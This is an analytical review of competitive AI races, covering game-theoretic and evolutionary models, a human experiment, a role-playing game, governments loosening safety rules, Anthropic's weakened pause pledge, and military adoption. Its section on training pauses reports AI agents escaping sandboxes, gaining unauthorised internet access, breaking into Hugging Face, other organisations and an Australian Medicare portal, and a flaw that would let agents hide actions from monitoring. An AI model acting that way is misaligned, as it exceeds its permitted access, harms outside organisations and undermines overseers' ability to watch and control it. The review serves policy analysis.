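A leading state could also keep developing AI but promise not to use it to threaten its rivals' survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable, so that a frightened rival would not attack first. A believable promise would also make coming second less bad, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

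Promises are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for signals that require the United States to give up or risk something. Spending money that it can't recover even if it keeps its word is weak evidence, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would spend it too and wait. Breaking a public promise would damage the country's reputation, but a state with overwhelming power might not care. They see more potential in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise and recover if it kept it. However, the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than domination, and a later government might have different aims.

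The United States could also build AI systems that cannot or will not help threaten another state's survival. For this to reassure its rivals, they would have to believe that all the systems they know about have these limits and that no secret systems exist. Both claims are hard to verify, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

Partial reassurance might still be enough to keep rivals from risking a war. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that AI could give any state such power, or may expect an American lead to be temporary. Rivals who held either view would need less reassurance.

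### Limits on use

Agreements to limit the use of AI matter mainly where rival states share the risk, as with automated nuclear launch decisions or cyberattacks that could spread out of control.

Retaliation may enforce limits on use better than limits on development. Abraham and colleagues note that rivals who interact indefinitely and care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. In a race to AGI, however, the winner may end the game before anyone can punish it, while a state that breaks a limit on military AI use usually has to deal with the same rivals the following year.

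But a state can break a limit on use much faster than it can catch up in research. Once it has a capable model, it may only need to change some software or give the model new instructions. If the countries in Gan's model had one week to discover cheating instead of 12 months, the monitoring needed for deterrence would cost about 30 times what either gains from cooperating. Rivals would have to rely on punishing a violation afterwards, which is little help if the first use decides a war.

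Rivals must also be able to see a violation to punish it. They can easily see driverless taxis or AI products on public sale, and Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can hardly profit from a secret advance without revealing it in its products. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is used to serve hospitals or to plan cyberattacks. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that a person controls.

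Automated nuclear launch decisions would be especially hard to observe, because the software would run inside a state's most secret command systems. Several governments have given assurances that they will not leave such decisions to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that some nuclear powers would probably not keep to them, citing the appeal of automated systems to weaker states and the precedent of the Soviet "dead hand" system. Inspectors could check the software directly, but they might then learn how to disable it.

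## Experiments and simulation games

The game-theoretic models above assume that each side works out its best choice. In practice, people often copy whoever seems to be doing well, or react to what a rival has just done. Evolutionary models, experiments and role-playing games allow for this behaviour.

### When players copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of 100 players who race in pairs to develop AI. Each player follows one of three strategies:

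- always take precautions
- never take precautions
- take precautions in the first round, then copy the rival's last move

A safe player spends 1 per round on precautions. An unsafe player spends nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. In each round the two players share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe player may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. A monitor may also catch an unsafe player, who then loses that round's benefit. Players tend to switch to strategies that have earned more.

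The result depends on how long the race lasts. In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so it far outweighs the benefit of 4. Let *s* be the speed of an unsafe player and *p* the probability of a setback.

If everyone is unsafe, players finish *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. They would earn more by all being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means that

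*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But players copy whoever earns most, and an unsafe player can earn more by beating a safe one. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives *s* times as fast. Safe play therefore has the advantage only if

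*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With a speed of 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Probability of a setback | Play that spreads by copying | Play that earns more if everyone adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the middle range. With five players in each race, that range extends up to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one of them will be unsafe and win. The thresholds stay the same if a setback also destroys the rival's earnings, since a safe player who has lost the race has few earnings left to destroy.

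In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the regular benefits matter more. If nobody monitors the players, two safe players earn 1 each per round and two unsafe players earn 2 each, so both do better by being safe only when the risk of a setback is above 50%. But players who start safe and then copy their rivals have an advantage over unsafe players whenever the risk is above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, safe players can therefore have the advantage even though two unsafe players would earn more on average. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

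That conclusion depends partly on the formula's questionable assumption that a player who copies an unsafe rival never suffers a setback, even though copying makes it unsafe in almost every round. If that player ran the same risk as its rival, the 25% threshold would rise to 50%, and without monitoring there would be no range in which players were too careful. The model also counts only the players' own earnings, not harm to the public.

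Monitoring works much better in long races. If a monitor catches half of all unsafe rounds there, players who always take precautions have the advantage at every level of risk. In a short race, a round's benefit is so small compared with the prize that even losing it in every later round does not change the result. Adoption is more like the long race. The threat of withdrawing an unsafe product could therefore restrain a careless adopter but do little to restrain a developer who expects to win a decisive advantage soon.

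### An experiment with private risk

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tried similar rules on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited participants online and paired each with an anonymous rival. Each participant played a company in a technological race.

In every round, each participant chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe participant earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The participant who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If they were level, they split the prize.

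The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. If participants tied, each faced their own risk of a setback. A setback did not reduce the rival's earnings.

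The average earnings from always making the same choice would be:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two participants did far better if both were always safe than if both were always unsafe. Yet they often chose Unsafe:

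| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither held. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure these attitudes, they asked participants to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble participants picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race.

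Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and participants chose Unsafe significantly more often in it than in the other two. But they ran the three versions on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitudes, the differences between versions from the second round onwards were no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much the level of risk matters.

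### Responses to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607). Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

This estimate applies to participants who had just chosen Safe themselves and were about level with their rival. The type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being less safe throughout, gave a coefficient of only 0.282, meaning the odds were about 1.3 times as high. That result fell just short of statistical significance.

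The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out participants' first choices. A fear of falling behind should be most visible after a participant had chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe, but the coefficients in the same regression add up to almost no effect of position in that case. After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, they chose Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead.

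All these regressions also explain little of the variation in people's choices. Each choice depended on the whole race up to that point, so the regressions cannot show that a rival's move caused the choice that followed it.

### Why private risk did not stop the race

Participants had a stronger incentive to choose Unsafe than the table of average earnings suggests. Suppose one participant always chooses Safe in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%. The other can choose Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize instead of half, with only a 10% risk of a setback. This earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 from always choosing Safe.

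Losing was also almost as bad as having an accident, as it was when enmity was high in the variation on Armstrong and colleagues' model described above. A participant who always chose Safe against an unsafe rival would end up with about 5 units on average, while one who won and then had a setback would end up with nothing.

Under the rules, also, only winners and tied participants could suffer a setback, so someone with no chance of catching up could choose Unsafe for the higher earnings in each round without that risk. A state that is behind in adopting AI does not have this protection, since a faulty hospital system can harm its patients whether or not another country has a better one.

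Even so, these incentives do not fully explain the choices at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that, of four simple strategies, only starting with Safe and then copying the rival would be stable there. Two people following that strategy would never choose Unsafe, but participants chose it more than half the time. They may have expected their rivals to choose Unsafe or misjudged the risk, although everyone had to pass a comprehension test.

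Every version of the experiment also had a rival and a prize for winning. Unsafe choices paid more in each round as well as helping people win, so some participants might have made them even without competition. The results show that people will take large private risks in a race with a valuable prize, but not how much of that risk-taking was due to competition. They also do not show what people would do if both sides could gain without a winner, as states adopting AI often can.

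### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games offer players many more choices. In Intelligence Rising, one team plays the United States, another plays China, and two more play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, each team divides its research effort between projects and chooses two policy actions, such as imposing a regulation, forming an alliance or launching a cyberattack. Teams can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, often by rolling dice.

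*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies, think tanks and insurers, as well as students. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so.

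In almost every game, the facilitators offered teams the option to delay deploying the most advanced AI, but immediate safety concerns never led a team to do so. Teams playing companies urged governments to take safety seriously, but put most of their own research into capabilities and turned to safety only near the end. Some games included a pause in development before any team reached the most advanced level, and these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. Players were therefore more willing to hold back before the most advanced AI was within reach.

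Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. As a result, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war and came to think it essential to promise rival governments that they would keep their autonomy. Patell and Guest examine a similar promise of restraint, and players in the games seem to have found it hard to make such a promise believable.

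Players representing China's government were at least as careful about safety as those representing the US government. But most participants came from Europe and North America, so this result reflects how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. Of the games whose locations Gruetzemacher and colleagues list, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States and one in Singapore.

Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes. If even these players deploy dangerous systems, the pressure within the game must be strong. But they were playing leaders, and may have acted as recklessly as they expected real leaders to act. The results would then reflect worried experts' beliefs about governments rather than what governments would do.

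The game's design also produced some of the findings. The designers wanted companies to move ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so the slow government policy that facilitators often observed is weak evidence about real governments. The facilitators helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the others, they relied largely on memory and on reports they had written for some clients.

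### From players to governments

Governments may be less careful than the participants in the experiment were, because participants who suffered a setback lost their own money, while a minister who approves an unsafe AI system may never be harmed by it and may have left office before it fails. Even a risk confined to one state can therefore fall mainly on people who had no part in the decision.

Courts and legislatures can stop a reckless government decision, but elections can make policy less consistent. In Intelligence Rising, a change of party in the American presidency often disrupted agreements with other countries, although the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch convincingly between presidents of different parties.

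The threat of later punishment can help states cooperate, but it was weak in both the experiment and the game. Participants in the experiment faced an anonymous rival for about nine rounds, and in Intelligence Rising nobody could punish a team that broke an agreement on the last turn. In everyday uses of AI, states would therefore probably cheat less often than these players did, though perhaps not in a race to superintelligence.

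The choice between Safe and Unsafe leaves out most of what a careful government could do, such as testing a system in one hospital before using it in a hundred, keeping a person in charge of risky decisions, or inviting foreign inspectors. The 56% rate of Unsafe choices therefore does not show how often states would cut safety. The tendency to copy a rival's last move is more likely to apply to states, because researchers have often found similar copying in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If it does apply, one state's visible carelessness could spread to others, and a state's precautions would be more likely to reassure rivals that can see them.

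## What governments and developers have done under competition

Since early 2025, several governments have dropped or postponed AI safety rules, often citing competition. In the same period, developers have stopped training and held back a model. A loosened rule is evidence of racing only if the government would have kept the rule without a rival. Governments also drop rules because of company lobbying, a general dislike of regulation, or bad drafting.

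### The Paris summit

In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most capable AI models. When France hosted a later summit in the series in February 2025, the main subject was investment. The US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement.

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the Paris summit as part of a wider move away from AI safety. In 2023 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers that included testing for biological threats. The group's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Wiaterek and colleagues saw a similar emphasis on development over risk at a 2025 summit of African countries in Kigali.

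Some of the change was only in wording. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech, but several countries' institutes continued to jointly test models for threats. A government that stops studying bias may still be as worried about catastrophes as it was before.

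Kraus considers the change of administration in Washington a major cause. Donald Trump's officials wanted to beat China, but they also objected to European fines on American technology companies, and some Republicans saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. Both complaints would have existed without an AI race. Washington was also threatening allies with tariffs, which gave them a reason to avoid quarrelling with it over AI.

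In 2022 France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, before Trump's re-election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". American pressure does not explain this change. In the meantime, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". This is fairly good evidence that competition weakened a government's support for safety rules. But France was more worried about much larger American companies than about a hostile state, and its national interest is hard to separate from Mistral's interests.

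### Rules in the United States, China and Europe

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. That May, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban, which did not become law, warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

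Abiri shows that AI companies used the same argument. OpenAI told the U.S. government that state-level rules could weaken national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Both companies would save money under lighter rules even if China had no AI industry, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believe about the race with China.

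Abiri finds that China has also relaxed some rules to compete, though less than the United States has. In July 2023 it dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, but it still required companies to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. Because the Chinese government debates policy in private, scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts. China's remaining rules weaken the claim that any American regulation would help an unregulated rival.

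In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The following year, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. According to The National Law Review, the new deadlines are December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards they would use to comply were late. It also wanted to reduce costs for European firms. The missing standards might have forced a delay even without foreign competition. The law that postponed the duties also banned some uses of AI, including generating child sexual abuse material.

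American states have continued to regulate. Illinois passed a law on audits of AI developers, and Kraus counts 18 new AI laws in California and others in Texas and Utah. State legislators may find it easier to put local voters' worries first because they are not responsible for competition with China. Legislators in large states can also expect developers to accept some costs to keep selling there. But states also compete for investment. Colorado's governor, who signed a major AI law in 2024, later supported a federal ban on state AI rules.

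### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and aims to limit catastrophic risks from the company's models. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced it with a third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor, under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

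GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason for weakening its safety promise as a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. This is the clearest case in the civilian record of a developer weakening such a promise because of its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lends the argument some support, because in its model, when one laboratory slows to a safer pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. But Anthropic would also have lost customers by pausing, so it had a commercial reason for the change.

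In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the change as an honest admission that Anthropic was not ready to keep its commitment. If he is right, the old pledge offered less protection than it appeared to, so dropping it reduced safety less than the change in wording suggests. But even a pledge that a company might break can have some effect, because employees and customers can hold the company to it.

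Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for published risk reports, external reviews and a plan for improving safety. Its appendix of commitments related to competitors remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). Outside reviewers may make it harder for Anthropic to ignore a danger. But thezvi objects that the company has largely replaced firm limits with its own judgement of whether a model's benefits exceed its risks.

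### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems.

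In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits the company set.

Anthropic made similar decisions that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It had weakened its pledge to pause six months earlier.

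These pauses count against the prediction that competing developers will never slow down, but they were short and covered only part of each company's work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after blocking internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

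On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

Both companies also had selfish reasons to pause. A developer whose agents break into other organisations can face lawsuits and investigations and lose customers. A model that does not stay within its limits is also a worse product. The training pauses came after accidents, so they are weak evidence about whether a developer would stop over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company acted on its own tests before releasing the model.

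Spending on safety could show whether these decisions were part of a lasting change, but no reliable public figures compare developers' safety budgets or staff over time. Companies can also define safety differently. One might count an engineer who stops a model from leaking passwords as working on safety, while another might count the same engineer under security or product. A developer's safety budget could also grow while shrinking as a share of its total spending. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its safety institute, but this figure covers only the government's own work.

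### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government had not chosen to develop or run the agent and had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested it. Some of the risk of an American company's decision therefore fell on another country's public services.

Access to a portal is much less serious than the shared disasters in most models of AI races. But unauthorised access can create work for officials even if nobody steals or changes anything, because they have to find out what the agent did and close the gap it used. A state can reduce this risk by securing its own systems, but it then pays for protection against someone else's experiments. Other outsiders were affected besides Australia, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity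 involving its agents.

OpenAI bore some of the cost of its agents' behaviour through its pauses and repairs, so *s* in the prisoner's dilemma above was above 0 but below 1. An incident like this could also slow adoption in a careful country if its citizens blamed AI in general, much as Italians turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

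Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The case for safe adoption uses the same reasoning. The companies may also have hoped to avoid stricter laws, although the White House was considering making their commitments binding. An agreement that covers several rivals also makes paying for audits less of a disadvantage for any one company.

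In December the White House and the companies set dates for the work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

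The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the agreement has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors.

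Earlier voluntary promises give some reason to doubt that companies will keep those in the Accord. Abiri notes that leading developers promised in 2023 to help people identify AI-generated content, but describes the large-scale rollout as "sporadic to nonexistent". The Accord's fixed dates should at least make it easier to see whether companies have kept their promises.

### Talks between the United States and China

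In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later said the two countries want to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

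Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. However, no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

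The US and Chinese governments kept competing. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said "we have to be careful".

Both leaders had reasons for the talks besides safety. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes Xi's warmth towards Trump as a way to slow new export controls and protect a trade truce. Promising to cooperate on AI was an easy way to show goodwill. It also partly restored contact from the Biden years, when Biden and Xi agreed to limit AI in nuclear decisions and their officials held talks in Geneva.

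An incident channel would hardly slow AI development in either country, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that either would slow down. The channel could still reduce risks they share. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, a quick warning could help China contain the agent and make officials less likely to mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. Sharing testing methods could also make accidents less likely, though each government will probably hold back methods that reveal what its models can do.

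### Whether leads last

Abiri argues that dropping safety rules to win the AI race fails even if national security is the only goal, and rejects all three assumptions behind the policy.

Abiri compares the best American and Chinese models to show that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers, the American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though private AI investment in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing, published models, and researchers who take their expertise to new employers.

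These figures probably exaggerate how much China caught up. When two models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one is much better at harder tasks. A country can also match its rival's best model but have less of the computing power needed to serve millions of users.

Even a short lead could matter if a country could use it to gain a lasting advantage. Abiri accepts that dropping safety rules might make sense if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Such benefits are more plausible for a system that could disable a rival's defences than for one that helps with accounting.

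### Whether rules slow innovation and adoption

Abiri's best argument that rules need not slow innovation is that predictable rules can be faster to follow than unpredictable ones. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the most recent period he cites. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" where firms could test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut authorisation time by 40%, and firms in it were 50% more likely to raise money.

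Both examples compare a slow form of regulation with a better one, so they are good evidence that governments can make rules less burdensome, but they do not show that a regulated company moves faster than an unregulated one. The drug reform let the regulator charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, so a government that wants quick AI testing may also have to pay for it. Investors may have preferred the firms in the British sandbox partly because the regulator had selected them.

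Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. He credits California's zero-emission rules with helping to create Tesla, but those rules created demand for electric cars, and a testing requirement does not create demand for a new product in the same way. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main cause of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, rather than AI.

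Abiri also gives examples of rules that caused delay, such as China's security assessment, which held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months. That is longer than the few months by which the best models often lead their followers. But Baidu could keep developing the chatbot while it waited, and most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what documents they needed. This supports Nguyen's view that much of the cost of compliance comes at the start.

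Rules can have a more lasting effect on small firms. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90% of small banks said their compliance costs had risen, and many stopped offering some mortgages and loans. AI rules could similarly lead a small clinic to give up a useful product because it cannot afford the paperwork, while a large hospital goes ahead with it. In the experiment described earlier, American managers who read about AI regulation planned to adopt less AI.

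Abiri responds that bad rules do not justify having none. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital rules impose costs but attributes most of Europe's technology gap with the United States to other causes, including fragmented capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws. The best available evidence indicates that some rules delay adoption, especially at first and in small firms, so it does not fully support his claim that well-designed rules need not sacrifice speed at all. A government can limit the delay by concentrating the most expensive tests on the few developers of powerful models instead of making every user repeat them.

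### Whether speed brings security

Abiri argues that a country that drops its rules also weakens its own defences. AI already makes false videos and fraudulent emails cheap to produce. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. Labels that show where an image came from could help, but a company has little reason to pay for them if its competitors don't. He warns that within a few years models could also help people without specialist training make biological weapons.

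Abiri's own evidence on short leads weakens the case for acting alone. If foreign developers can match an American model within months, an American rule may only delay the danger. A short delay is still useful if governments use it to prepare. They can also regulate activities inside their borders, whoever built the model, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Limits on the models themselves are less effective unless other countries adopt them too.

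A country whose developers have the best models may find security weaknesses before its enemies do. While testing its defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them. This is some evidence that capable AI can improve security, but OpenAI found the flaw during safety work that it had paused training to do.

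## Military adoption under competitive pressure

Armed forces have stronger reasons to hurry than most users of AI, because a rival that gains an advantage can defeat them. They also find it harder to learn whether a system works, since they may go years without using it against an enemy.

### Cost and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Cost depends partly on whether companies already make the underlying technology for civilian customers. Reorganising is harder for a force that defines its mission narrowly, spends little on experiments or has an old bureaucracy.

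| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Almost everyone adopts it quickly | Newer and more flexible organisations adopt it first (suicide bombing among militant groups) |
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt it (nuclear weapons) | Very few states adopt it (aircraft carriers) |

Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but its navy saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. The United States and Japan learned to build fleets around carriers and had overtaken Britain by the Second World War. As in Ding's economic cases, the country that invented the technology did not benefit most from it.

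AI fits more than one cell of the table. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than a particular weapon. If armed forces mostly need AI that resembles commercial products, Horowitz expects it to spread quickly and early leads to be short. Leads would last longer if the most valuable systems had no civilian equivalent. How much an armed force must reorganise also depends on the use. A program that drafts supply orders changes little, while one that recommends targets changes what staff officers do and who is responsible for mistakes. The theory therefore implies that most armed forces will soon use AI for office work but will differ more in how they use it to fight.

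Paul Scharre of CNAS, who studies autonomous weapons, told the podcast interviewer Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget and that the real competition is over which organisation has the culture to adopt it.

Horowitz's theory has no separate variable for safety. But a force that can retrain its people and revise its procedures can probably also test systems well, so careful forces may adopt AI faster even if their care isn't the cause. Reliability may not be enough to get a system adopted, because officers can resist it even if it works perfectly when it threatens their branch or careers.

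### What testing costs and saves

Sullivan's argument that doubt slows adoption also applies to armed forces. A commander who distrusts a targeting program will have staff check its results by hand, which uses up the time it was supposed to save. Allies who share airspace or a computer network have to trust the program too. If it fails badly, the armed force may have to withdraw the program when it is needed most.

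The argument for fielding weapons quickly is that an enemy can attack during testing. Suppose an army at war can field a drone now that hits its target 60% of the time, or spend a year on tests and field one that hits 90% of the time. Either way, it launches the same number every month once the drone is fielded. If the war lasts less than three more years, the untested drone scores more hits in total. But suppose one in ten untested drones hits the army's own troops, and testing removes the fault. If each such accident cancels out three hits, the tested drone catches up after 18 months.

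In peacetime, delaying deployment for a year of testing does no harm on the battlefield unless war breaks out before the testing ends. Governments cannot know whether that will happen, so a state that expects an attack soon has a better reason to hurry than one that only wants to stay ahead.

### Fielding systems before testing them

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that military competition in AI is dangerous even though it is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for unusually fast growth in military spending, often above 10% a year. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget. Scharre prefers the term *security dilemma*, meaning that steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure.

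One danger to both sides is that fighting may escalate too fast for people to control. If one side lets machines make decisions, its rivals may do the same to keep up, even if the machines make worse decisions than people. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets in a similar way. Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but nobody can impose a halt on two opposing armies.

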